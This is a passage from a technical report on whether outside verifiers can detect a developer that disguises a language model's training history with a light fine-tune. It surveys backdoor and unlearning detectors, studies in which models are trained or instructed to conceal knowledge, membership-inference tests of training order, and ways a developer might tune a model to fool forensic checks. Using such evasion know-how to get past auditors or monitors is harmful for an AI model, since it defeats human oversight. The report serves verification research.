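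They think the mark is a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model lowers its error by always favoring that subject. When they removed the direction from the activations, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of the three models also got better at predicting ordinary text, as this explanation implies.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakens the traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the false fact made a large difference. When there were equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming only the general topic. Two of the three models still learned the false facts almost as well, but the third learned them less well. Training on fewer examples also weakened the traces, but the models learned less. Fine-tuning on a somewhat wider field left fainter but partly readable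 traces, and broad chat training left "minimal or no detectable traces".

### Erased knowledge

WeightWatch had uneven results when Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on three published unlearning models. It flagged 95 percent of responses about the erased subject from a model trained to break down when asked for harmful content, and 91 percent from one trained on rewritten facts about Harry Potter. It flagged only 36 percent from Zephyr-RMU, a model with its knowledge of hazardous biology and hacking suppressed. False alarms stayed below 2 percent.

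Much of the knowledge in Zephyr-RMU could be recovered. Unlearning had cut its score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2, but the score rose to 56.2 when Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from its activations as it ran. The same treatment worked less well on the Harry Potter model, which mentioned the books again but credited them to the wrong author. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports similar reversals after a small amount of further fine-tuning, and attributes them to knowledge that the unlearning had suppressed without erasing. A verifier who suspects a disguise might likewise train a copy of the model briefly to see whether its measurements return to what a longer run would produce, though nobody appears to have tested this.

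Some auditors can detect unlearning from a model's outputs alone. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers that told unlearned models from their originals with more than 90 percent accuracy, even on questions unrelated to the erased topic. Larger models were easier to detect. On unrelated questions, the signal was clearest in the activations just before the output, and a detector trained on one model often worked on others. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that an outsider may be able to infer which topics a developer erased even when no question recovers the knowledge.

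These detectors may be responding more to the damage unlearning does to a model than to the missing knowledge. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models hide what they knew about harmless subjects such as athletes or wars, then asked them for short stories. A classifier detected concealment produced by fine-tuning more than 95 percent of the time, even when its training examples included neither the model nor the topic. But the fine-tuned models also wrote worse stories, which were less fluent and averaged 228 distinct three-token sequences, compared with 314 for models that hid the same subjects on a secret instruction in the prompt.

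The secret instruction did not change the weights and was much harder to detect. In models with 70 billion parameters or more, the classifiers did no better than chance. They had some success with smaller models, so concealment can leave a faint trace in the text without any obvious loss of quality. Ashok and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the weights so they can run the model without the hidden instruction. The verifier in the invented case already has that access, but the developer's change is in the weights.

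### Would a disguise leave marks like these?

Backdoors and erased topics are easy to find partly because their training examples have so much in common. Zhong and Raghunathan show this for the extreme case in which a matrix receives the same input v at every step. After T steps of gradient descent, the total change is

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and each g is the error signal at one step. However long the training lasts, the change has a rank of 1. Examples that all contain the same trigger or concern the same subject come fairly close to this case, so their effects pile up in a few directions. Varied text gives the matrix many different inputs and spreads the change out.

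A disguising fine-tune could easily use varied training data. The invented developer wants its model to pass for one trained on 10 trillion tokens, and might try to shift its average prediction error, its quantization damage or the distribution of its singular values. These all depend on the whole model, so the developer would probably train on a broad mixture of text to shift them without making the model worse. There would then be no trigger for Khilar's method to identify and no single subject for Minder's agent to guess.

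In the earlier example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a change of strength 0.0128 in a single direction was twice as strong as needed to stand out. If the developer spread the same total change evenly over 385 directions, the number Xie and Alanwar found for one full fine-tune, each direction would have a strength of about 0.00065, a tenth of what it needs to stand out. The verifier couldn't rely on the total size either, because the disguise would add only about 0.1 percent to the energy of the noise.

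Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of chat training, which is a broad form of fine-tuning, and mixing in ordinary text removed most of the traces of narrow training. A disguise made entirely of ordinary text would leave even fewer traces. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied WeightWatch to OLMo 7B, whose post-training data is public. They found three directions related to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up about 0.1 percent of the data, but none for politics, which made up 2 to 4 percent. A topic's share of the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether it will appear among the strongest directions.

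The reference checkpoint also affects how closely backdoor experiments match the case of a disguising fine-tune. In the experiments of Khilar and of Petrowitsch and colleagues, poisoned examples made up 12.5 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data. Suppose the verifier had a checkpoint from the true end of pretraining, and the developer had also done 45 billion tokens of honest post-training, as for Olmo 3. The 10 billion disguising tokens would then be 18 percent of the training between that checkpoint and the final model, which is within the range tested. But if the developer handed over its checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens, the disguise would be only 0.05 percent of the training after the checkpoint. None of the backdoor studies tested a share near that low.

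The verifier also cannot count on the fine-tune noticeably damaging the model. The developer wants to keep the model useful, so it has a reason to stop fine-tuning before the model's writing becomes repetitive. A slight loss of quality might even support a false declaration that the model was trained on 10 trillion tokens rather than 30 trillion, since a model trained on less data should be somewhat worse.

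For these reasons, a detection rate of 93 or 95 percent on backdoors or unlearning shouldn't be quoted as the chance of catching a disguise. A verifier could make some disguised models itself and train a classifier on them, as researchers have done for unlearning. Ashok and colleagues had encouraging success with unfamiliar models and topics, but their training examples used the same concealment method as the models they tested. A real developer might use a method the verifier hadn't thought of.

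Comparing a suspect model with clean ones should carry over to disguise fine-tunes better than the detection rates will. Khilar's scores were almost useless without clean fine-tunes to compare them with, and Petrowitsch and colleagues caught a false detection by using controls. For a suspected disguise, the matching control would be an honest fine-tune on ordinary data, of the same length and from the same checkpoint. If the control's measurements moved as far and in the same direction as the declared model's, the verifier would have no sign of a disguise.

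Some disguises might be narrow enough for existing methods to detect. In the experiment that defeated an ancestry fingerprint, the attacker knew which inputs the check would use and trained against them. Training on a small, fixed set of inputs is more like planting a backdoor than like general post-training, and it could leave a few strong directions in the weight difference. An easy first test would be to run WeightWatch and the activation comparison on models attacked this way, to see whether an attempt to fool a forensic check leaves a detectable trace.

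## Which traces of a training history can one light fine-tune not change together?

A disguising fine-tune on ordinary text may leave no trigger, subject or strong direction for a verifier to find, but the verifier might still detect it from the properties it failed to change. A training run shapes many properties, including how well the model predicts text, how much quantization damages it, how large its weights are and which training data it has memorized best. In an honestly declared model, these all come from one history, so they should be consistent with each other. A short fine-tune that shifts one of them and leaves the others may produce a combination that no honestly declared model has, even though each measurement looks normal by itself.

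Nobody appears to have tried this on a disguised model. The evidence comes from research on the separate measurements and on what changes them.

### An example with two signals

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the verifier measures two signals in models of the declared size whose developers really did stop training at about 10 trillion tokens. It expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the average for these models, with negative scores for models that look more heavily trained. Scores vary because developers use different data and settings, but the two signals rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9.

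The developer's model, trained on 30 trillion tokens, scores −2 on both signals. The disguising fine-tune brings the second signal back to 0, which looks normal, but leaves the first at −2. Alone, the first signal has a p-value of 0.046, since about one honestly declared model in 22 would score at least that far from the average in either direction.

Together they are far more suspicious. Honest models that score 0 on the second signal also score close to 0 on the first, with a spread of only √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44 standard deviations. A score of −2 is 4.6 times that spread. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average while allowing for correlation, gives the same answer. For scores x and y with correlation ρ, its square is

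d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²),

which here is 4/0.19, or about 21. If honest scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the probability of a squared distance this large is e^(−d²/2), or about 3 × 10⁻⁵. With k signals, the verifier would use the full table of correlations and compare d² with a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom.

| What the developer does | First signal | Second signal | d² | p-value |
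|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies but adds no disguise | −2 | −2 | 4.2 | 0.12 |
| Corrects only the second signal | −2 | 0 | 21.1 | 0.00003 |
| Corrects the second and moves the first halfway | −1 | 0 | 5.3 | 0.07 |
| Corrects both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A disguise that corrects only one signal is easier to detect than the undisguised lie. But the verifier loses most of this advantage if the fine-tune also moves the first signal halfway back, and all of it if the fine-tune corrects both. The p-value in the second row also depends heavily on the correlation. It would be 0.004 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.07 at 0.5, so the verifier would need an accurate estimate of the correlation, which is hard to get from a few honest models.

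The verifier therefore wants signals that are strongly correlated in honest models but that a short fine-tune would change separately. Many plausible signals have only one of these properties.

### What changes each signal

The most direct signal is the model's loss on text like its pretraining data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, give the standard formula,

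loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. If β were 0.3, going from 10 to 30 trillion tokens would shrink the last term by 28 percent.

Fine-tuning on new material usually raises this loss, because the model forgets some of what it knew. In 1,500 fine-tuning runs on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, Bethune and colleagues found that they could predict the rise from the model's size, the amount of fine-tuning data and the share of pretraining text mixed in. Mixing in 1 percent prevented most of the forgetting. For fine-tuning on scientific papers, their fitted constants imply that it cuts the main term of the rise to about a quarter. A developer can therefore raise the loss a little or keep it almost unchanged. The invented developer needs only a small rise, to the level of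 a model with less training.

Quantization damage is also fairly easy to change. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* gives a formula in which the damage grows with D^0.525, where D is the number of training tokens, so three times the tokens would mean 1.8 times the damage. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports a similar relationship. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues traced most of that growth to the learning rate schedule and also found that averaging checkpoints reduces the damage. The released SmolLM3 is a weighted average of two checkpoints and suffers less damage than either of them, so a developer can change the amount of damage without further training.

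A closely related signal is how much the loss rises when someone adds random noise of a fixed size to the weights. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that this rise grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, in models with 15 to 90 million parameters trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Quantization also disturbs the weights slightly, so the two signals probably correlate strongly in honestly declared models. But they would make a poor pair for detecting a disguise, because a fine-tune that made the model less sensitive to rounding would probably make it less sensitive to noise too.

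The relative sizes of a matrix's singular values are much harder to shift. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *The Stability of Singular Distribution* that these proportions settle early in pretraining while the weights themselves keep changing. In one GPT-2 run, the change per step fell about a hundredfold after the first 1,000 steps. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models further training on mathematics, code and other subjects, then restored the earlier singular values. The models performed just as well, because the values had hardly changed. A light fine-tune would probably not alter such a stable property much, but the same stability makes it little help in telling whether a run lasted 10 trillion tokens or 30 trillion.

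Weight norms (the overall size of each matrix) don't measure the number of training tokens either. In the 1-billion-parameter models of Borodin and colleagues, they peaked at around 100 billion tokens. Norms also depend strongly on training settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) shows that they rise as the learning rate warms up and shrink as it falls again. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), one model was trained with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, but only early in its run. Its norms still ended at 60 to 66 percent of those in a run without weight decay.

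A verifier could use the norms to check a developer's explanation for unusually low quantization damage. If the developer says that it never lowered the learning rate very far, small norms would count against that explanation, because lowering the learning rate also shrinks the norms. Honest post-training can also produce low quantization damage with small norms, so the verifier would need to compare the model with honest models that had gone through similar post-training.

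The verifier could also train a copy of the model further and see how it changes. Borodin and colleagues found that after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, further training changed some attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) far more than others, and which ones changed depended on the subject. After only 20 billion tokens, the changes were spread more evenly across heads. This pattern would be hard to fake, but the two training lengths differed by a factor of 200, while the invented developer's false claim is off by a factor of about three.

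Other methods estimate the mixture of data. A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, learns frequent combinations first, so its vocabulary reflects the text used to build it. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) describes how earlier researchers used this to estimate the proportions of languages or sources. A light fine-tune doesn't change the tokenizer, so a conflict between its vocabulary and the declared data would remain. But the developer may have built the tokenizer from different text than it used for pretraining. A survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), describes another method that uses text the model generates, and *LLMSurgeon* (2026) uses GPT-2 models with known mixtures, one of them 70 percent books, as a controlled test. Proportions don't show the total number of tokens, whichever method is used.

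### Memory of the training order

A palimpsest is a scraped and reused parchment on which traces of the earlier writing are still visible. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues apply the word to language models, which memorize recent training text best but keep fainter traces of older text. *Position* (2026), a paper urging more research on how models develop during training, reports that the first experiments found no effect of training order on memorization, but better methods later confirmed one.

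The test takes a large random sample of snippets from the training data, along with the point in the run at which the model saw each one. For every snippet, it computes

s = log(probability under the suspect model) − log(probability under a reference model).

The reference model is one the tester knows is unrelated. Subtracting its score corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others, which cuts the number of snippets needed to about a tenth. The test then computes Spearman's rank correlation between s and each snippet's position in training.

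Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should not systematically favour the later snippets. Every order is equally likely, as with the hidden units in the test of shared ancestry, so the same t formula gives a p-value with a false-alarm rate known in advance. The real correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but a large enough sample makes them detectable. With a million snippets, a correlation of 0.01 gives t = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³. A correlation of 0.001 gives t = 1 and a p-value of 0.16, so the tester would need more snippets.

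Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 public fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo. The original developers or others had made these with methods that included supervised fine-tuning, preference training and averaging. For 25 of the 29 Pythia derivatives, at least one version of the test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less. All 12 OLMo derivatives had p-values below 10⁻⁴, and nine had p-values below 10⁻¹³. Six models with no connection to Pythia's training runs had p-values above 0.1, as expected.

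The test also showed that one model's documentation was wrong. The public model pythia-2.8b-deduped was supposedly trained on the Pile, a text collection, with duplicates removed. Testing it against the order of that data gave a p-value of 0.91, which is no evidence that it was trained in that order. Testing it against the order of the original Pile gave a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰. The likely cause is a mislabelled file, and many researchers had used the model to study training without noticing. The test could expose this false training history only because both data orders were public.

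In the invented case, the developer holds the ordered data and decides what to hand over. If it names the wrong dataset or makes up an order, the test should not find the correlation that an accurate record would produce. But the test works on a random sample of the data, so it would also pass a record that is true but incomplete.

A weak trace of the declared data order might still reveal that a training record is partial. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two OLMo models for traces of their first pass through the data after they had continued training. For one model, after 544 billion further tokens, a test with 64 million tokens of snippets gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For the other, after 2.3 trillion further tokens, even 256 million tokens of snippets gave a p-value only below 10⁻⁴. If the developer's hidden 20 trillion tokens came after the declared 10 trillion, the model's correlation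 with the declared order should be much weaker than that of an honestly declared model that had only post-training afterwards. The strength of the correlation could then be one signal in a joint test. Nobody has calibrated it for this purpose, and it also depends on the model's size, since larger models memorize more.

A verifier might eventually not need the developer's records. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on six sets of facts about real people under made-up names, one set after another. The model's average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training, and a simple classifier could distinguish facts in the first set from facts in the last more than 90 percent of the time. A direction found from only the last two sets also ordered the earlier ones correctly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest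 that someone able to fine-tune a model might therefore recover something about the order of its pretraining data, but they didn't test this.

### Recovering the fine-tuning mixture

With a reference checkpoint, the verifier can also ask what kind of data the late training used. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate this from the weights before and after fine-tuning, without any checkpoints in between. The method first blends the two sets of weights in 15 different proportions, as a stand-in for the unknown path between them:

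blend = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights.

At each blend, the method takes sample texts from every candidate domain and works out how training on each text would change the weights. Texts that would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model score highly. If texts about sport score higher than texts about business, the developer probably used more texts about sport. The method averages the scores for each domain. A small neural network, trained on fine-tunes with known mixtures, then turns these averages into estimated proportions.

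Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT-base and GPT-2-small, two early language models with little more than 100 million parameters each. They fine-tuned both on 5,000 examples at a time, using 40 different mixtures of domains for each of four datasets. The domains were categories within one dataset, such as topics of news stories. The average error in a domain's estimated share was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. On the dataset with ten categories, GPT-2's error was 0.064, barely better than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares. Blended weights worked better than real intermediate checkpoints, perhaps because real training paths are noisier.

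WARP estimates the mixture of data used in fine-tuning, but not the pretraining mixture or the number of tokens. In a joint test, it would limit the developer's choice of data, because a disguise would have to shift the targeted signature while using data that resembled the declared post-training. At present the limit would be loose, because the disguise in the earlier example with honest post-training made up 18 percent of the late training, which is not much larger than WARP's average error for GPT-2. The verifier would also have to guess the candidate domains correctly, and Huang and colleagues leave larger models and longer training pipelines to future work.

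### Could a developer match every measurement?

The invented model has 100 billion adjustable weights, and the verifier might have 20 measurements. Making all 20 look right puts 20 conditions on 100 billion unknowns. Keeping the model's scores on 1,000 benchmarks would add 1,000 more. A problem with so many more unknowns than conditions normally has a vast number of solutions, so a developer could in principle match every measurement it knows about. The ancestry fingerprint collapsed when an attacker trained against its known inputs, which suggests that this can also happen in practice.

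The count doesn't show that a solution lies close to the current weights, or that a short fine-tune could find it. For singular values, Weyl's inequality sets a minimum size for the weight change, and a verifier with a recent checkpoint might be able to see that change. No comparable limit is known for loss, quantization damage or memory.

The order test gives some evidence that matching everything would make the model worse. Three of the fine-tuned Pythia models gave p-values above or close to 10⁻⁵, and Kuditipudi and colleagues report that these models had a loss of between 4.5 and 5.6 on pretraining text, compared with about 3 for the models they came from. A rise from 3 to 4.5 means the model typically gives the correct next token less than a quarter of the probability it did before. But the developers weren't trying to evade anything, and all three models were small. Bethune and colleagues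 showed that including a little pretraining text in the fine-tuning data can prevent most forgetting, so a careful developer might damage the model much less.

Springer and colleagues found that a change of a given size did more harm to models with longer pretraining, which suggests that a disguising fine-tune should do more damage to a model with more hidden training. After instruction tuning, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They saw no such reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Even heavy damage might not deter the developer, which could keep an undisguised copy for its own use and give the damaged one to the verifier.

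The verifier could instead use measurements that the developer doesn't know about. Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments give this approach some support, since one family of tests detected backdoors that had evaded another. But a developer facing a verifier would try to evade every published test at once.

A developer would find it harder to prepare for a secret kind of measurement than for secret test inputs. A fine-tune that raises the loss on a million random web pages will probably raise it on a million others, so the developer needn't know which pages the verifier will choose. The verifier could build a secret measurement by training a neural network to read weights, using a "model zoo", a large set of networks with recorded histories. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes earlier networks of this kind that predict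 another network's accuracy, its settings and the number of passes it has made through the data. It is uncertain whether they would still work on a disguised model. A fine-tune that defeated one might defeat another trained on similar models, and a zoo of models with 100 billion parameters would be extremely expensive. The verifier would be better off if the developer had to commit to its weights before the verifier chose the tests.

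There is better evidence for the third reply, that a long history leaves traces in too many places for a short run to rewrite. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) surveys many kinds of lasting trace, including effects of data order. In Pythia, the order of the first 70,000 training steps was still detectable after another 70,000 (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁶). *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that continued pretraining only modestly reduced a model's ability to reproduce long passages of its original data. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model for 30 more passes on all six sets of facts mixed together, the classifier could still distinguish the first set from the last with 63 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent.

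A developer can change these memories by training on the data again. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues did this with one of the earlier sets, its activations moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Repeating all the pretraining data would take a long time. The invented developer's 10 billion disguising tokens could revisit only one in 3,000 of its 30 trillion training tokens. If the verifier drew a million snippets at random, about 330 would come from the revisited text, too few to change the overall correlation much. The developer could weaken the memory of all the snippets at once by damaging the model, but that would noticeably raise the model's loss.

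None of these experiments tested a deliberate attempt to rewrite the memory, so its resistance to one is still conjecture. Data order is the trace with the best evidence of lasting, but checking it also depends most on the developer's records. Ordinary fine-tuning already changes the signals that a verifier can measure without those records, such as loss and quantization damage.

Researchers could test all three replies on small models. One team could train a few hundred models for different lengths of time, then fine-tune some of the longer runs to match shorter ones on a published list of signals. A second team would then try to pick out the disguised models using its own measurements, which weren't on the list. The first team would also record how much each disguise reduced performance.

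## How often would an honest model be taken for a disguised one?

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the South Korean startup Sionic AI, publicly accused the Korean company Upstage of passing off a Chinese model as its own. Ko claimed that Upstage's 100-billion-parameter language model, Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered Solar in a government programme that required developers to train their models from scratch. The dispute ended in three days with Ko's apology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

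Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between some of the two models' weights (press reports gave 96.8 percent). Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the company's own correction, explains why this was weak evidence. The weights were scale factors from LayerNorm, a step that keeps the numbers passing between layers in a stable range. Each LayerNorm in these two models has 4,096 factors and multiplies each dimension of the model's internal representation by its own factor. The factors usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so two such lists point in broadly the same direction. Two untrained models of the same width, with every factor still at 1, would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 between these weights.

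A small invented example shows the problem. Take the lists (0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0). Their cosine is 0.987, although the first is low exactly where the second is high. Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, −0.1, 0), and the cosine between those is −1. For long, unrelated lists with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the cosine comes out at about

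1/√((1 + s₁²/m₁²)(1 + s₂²/m₂²)).

The cosine is 0.94 if the standard deviation is a quarter of the average in both lists, and 0.99 if it is a tenth.

Sionic AI repeated the comparison after subtracting the averages, which turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation. The similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. INTELLECT-3, which is a fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, had a correlation of about 1.0 with it. Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model, had a raw cosine of about 0.99 with Solar in its best-matching layer but a correlation of 0.02.

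Ko could have caught the error with only the two models he already had. Same-numbered layers of Solar and GLM had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, and different-numbered layers averaged 0.94. If Upstage had copied Solar's layers from GLM, each one should have resembled its GLM counterpart far more than it resembled GLM's other layers.

Sionic AI also checked that the fine-tuning behind INTELLECT-3 hadn't frozen the LayerNorm factors, which would have guaranteed a correlation of 1.0. The fine-tuning had changed more than 90 percent of the factors in the first three layers, though under 10 percent in most later ones. But one lightly changed derivative isn't enough to show how heavier training would affect the correlation, and the factors compared make up less than 0.0002 percent of the model. The company concluded that LayerNorm alone isn't enough to determine whether one model derives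 from another.

On 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the accusation by showing training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 more watched a livestream, according to Digital Today. KoreaTechDesk adds that the loss curves started high and fell gradually, as they should when training starts from random weights. These records were directly relevant to the science ministry's criteria for originality, which were random initial weights and a traceable training history. Kim also argued that LayerNorm was about 0.0004 percent of the model and that the other 99.9996 percent was completely different from other models. This argument was weaker, because showing that the rest is different requires comparing it with other models, whatever the size of LayerNorm.

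### Baselines that don't fit the model

Subtracting an average was enough to fix the Solar comparison, but a better formula alone is not enough for other measures, because honest models really do resemble each other. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* examines one of these measures, centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is the measure behind REEF, the fingerprint that labelled every unrelated pair in an earlier comparison as related. For each model, CKA builds a table of how similar the model's internal representations of different texts are to one another, then measures how well two models' tables agree.

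With 200 texts and 8,192 dimensions, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 out of 1. Random representations in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each table has large values only on its diagonal, where it compares a text with itself, and any two such tables look alike. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal cut the score to 0.001.

Even with the corrected formula, seven unrelated language models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, although REEF treats only scores below 0.5 as unrelated. When the researchers gave the same seven designs fresh random weights, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Much of the resemblance therefore came from training, probably because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways. In REEF's own setup, Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to an unrelated base model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version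 (0.674), so no threshold could have sorted both pairs correctly.

A verifier looking for a disguise would run into the same difficulty with fine-tunes, since clean fine-tunes in Khilar's backdoor study had a correlation of 0.78 with each other. Even a baseline of clean fine-tunes can be too narrow. A simpler version of Khilar's method, which only tests whether a model has a backdoor, flagged two of six clean models. Both were trained at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and scored 5 and 6 percent above the threshold.

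Khilar removed these false alarms by rescaling every model's weight difference to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. The method then flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that run. Zero out of six is weak evidence, however, because it is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39 percent. Rescaling also discards the size of the change, and an unexpectedly large change might give a verifier reason for suspicion.

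Tests meant to catch dishonest chatbot resellers can flag honest models if they are calibrated on the wrong kind of conversation. A dishonest reseller can start a conversation with the model a customer paid for and hand the rest to a cheaper one. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a model continuing a long conversation imitates the style of the earlier turns, so it writes differently than it would in a new one. Tests calibrated on new conversations flagged honest models in long ones at rates of up to 100 percent. Another standard test rejected all nine models tried.

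To solve this, Tian had the claimed model continue the same conversation several times and ranked the suspect reply among these continuations. This flagged 5.6 percent of honest replies and caught 81 percent of the substitutions after four turns. A verifier could likewise compare a declared model only with honest models that had gone through similar post-training, because a baseline of freshly pretrained models would make ordinary post-training look suspicious.

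### Ordinary practices that look like a disguise

Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. It comes late in training and can be short. The shape of the weight difference doesn't show what the training was for, since Altaf got the same shape after swapping half the preference labels. The verifier can instead test the model's behaviour, because after real preference training it should favour the better answers more strongly than the reference checkpoint does, including on new pairs of the same kind. There is no reason to expect that shift from extra training on ordinary text that was falsely declared as preference training. A developer could do both kinds of training, so the verifier should also repeat the declared stage and check whether it accounts for the whole change.

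Merging can also give an honest model unusual measurements. In SmolLM3, averaging checkpoints reduced the damage from quantization, and a verifier might mistake that reduction for a sign of disguise. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) traced 76 derived models to their base families, and the margins were narrowest for merged models.

Bin Adil and Aamir tried to recognise merges by measuring how much better a mixture of several models fits the weights than the best single candidate does. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge with some fine-tuning afterwards scores about 0.4. A model that isn't a merge can still score about 0.25, because adding a second candidate always improves the fit slightly. They therefore set the threshold at 0.30, but one real merge with a published recipe fell below it, at 0.219. A verifier would do better to ask the developer for the source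 models and the merge recipe. Most merging is simple arithmetic, so the verifier can repeat it and should get the same weights, apart from rounding.

Quantization-aware training is harder to tell apart from a disguise. The developer imitates low-precision rounding during training so that rounding does less damage to the finished model. The invented developer might also want to lower quantization damage, because less damage would suggest a shorter run. Some pretraining recipes also lower the damage from the start by preventing extreme values inside the model. An honest developer can usually point to a low-precision version that it released or used, and the model should tolerate that format best. But a dishonest developer could choose quantization-aware training as its disguise. The verifier would then have to rely on measurements largely unrelated to rounding, such as the model's memory of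 its training order.

Rounding a model's weights can make it look like a fine-tune. At 4 bits or fewer, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can label a plain quantized copy a fine-tune. It also makes the opposite mistake. It labelled Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune of Llama 2, a quantized copy, because its weights had a cosine of 0.9998 with the original's and the two models came in different number formats. The difference between the two models' weights should help distinguish rounding from fine-tuning. Simple rounding can't move a weight by more than half the gap between neighbouring allowed values, and the difference it leaves should be close to noise, while the differences for the fine-tunes that Altaf measured all had a few strong directions.

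Developers also change their data late in training for ordinary reasons. GLM-4.5's developers, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, say they trained it on 15 trillion tokens of general text and then on 7 trillion of code and reasoning. A verifier who measured the loss only on general text might underestimate how much training the model had received. Measuring the loss on code too would help, since a switch to code should improve predictions of code even if it worsens predictions of general text. A model altered to look less trained would more likely seem weaker on both.

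Marin, an open project that documents how it trains its models, describes a much messier case. While training its 32-billion-parameter model, the developers fixed an unstable loss by switching to the architecture of Qwen3 32B. Near the end, they discovered that the training data included questions from a mathematics benchmark and that their shuffling method was faulty, so they replaced both the data and the method. Someone who saw only the finished weights would find another company's architecture and a late change in the data and its order. Marin has published its reason for each change. The shuffling test for shared ancestry could separately check that the model shares Qwen's design but not its weights.

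### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that 1 percent of declared models are disguised, and that a test flags 90 percent of disguised models and 1 percent of honest ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are disguised and the test catches 90 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest models. A positive result is therefore right in 90 cases out of 189, or 48 percent of the time. In general, the share of positive results that are right is

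πw / (πw + (1 − π)a),

where π is the share of models that are disguised, w is the test's power (the share of disguised models that it flags) and a is its false-positive rate.

| Share of models disguised | Positives that are right, at 1% false positives | Positives that are right, at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 90% |

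The test's power matters much less than its false-alarm rate. If the test caught only 45 percent of disguised models, the 48 percent would fall to 31, but the 99 percent would fall only to 98. A verifier who plans to make accusations should therefore accept missing some disguises to get fewer false alarms. Bin Adil and Aamir made the same choice for their lineage tool.

Nobody knows what share of models are disguised. Successful verification would lower that share by deterring developers from disguising their models, so a larger proportion of the models it flagged would be honest.

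If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, a model that fails both has a 99 percent chance of being disguised. Independence is hard to achieve because the same honest training choice can affect both tests. Quantization-aware training, for example, would probably make an honest model look odd on tests of both rounding and added noise.

Running many tests and reporting the worst result has the opposite effect. With 20 independent tests, each with a 1 percent false-positive rate, 18 percent of honest models would fail at least one. To keep the overall rate at 1 percent, the verifier would need to set each test's rate at about 0.05 percent. Choosing a test after looking at the model is worse, because nobody can then say how many other comparisons might have seemed just as striking. Tian registered the experiments in advance, and a verifier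 could also publish its thresholds beforehand, even if it kept some of the test inputs secret.

At 48 percent, a positive result is a good reason to ask the developer questions, but not to announce a violation. Similarly, *Stemma* (2026), which presents another test of descent, warns against using its scores as the sole basis for enforcement and recommends reading them alongside development records and other technical evidence.

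### How many honest models are enough

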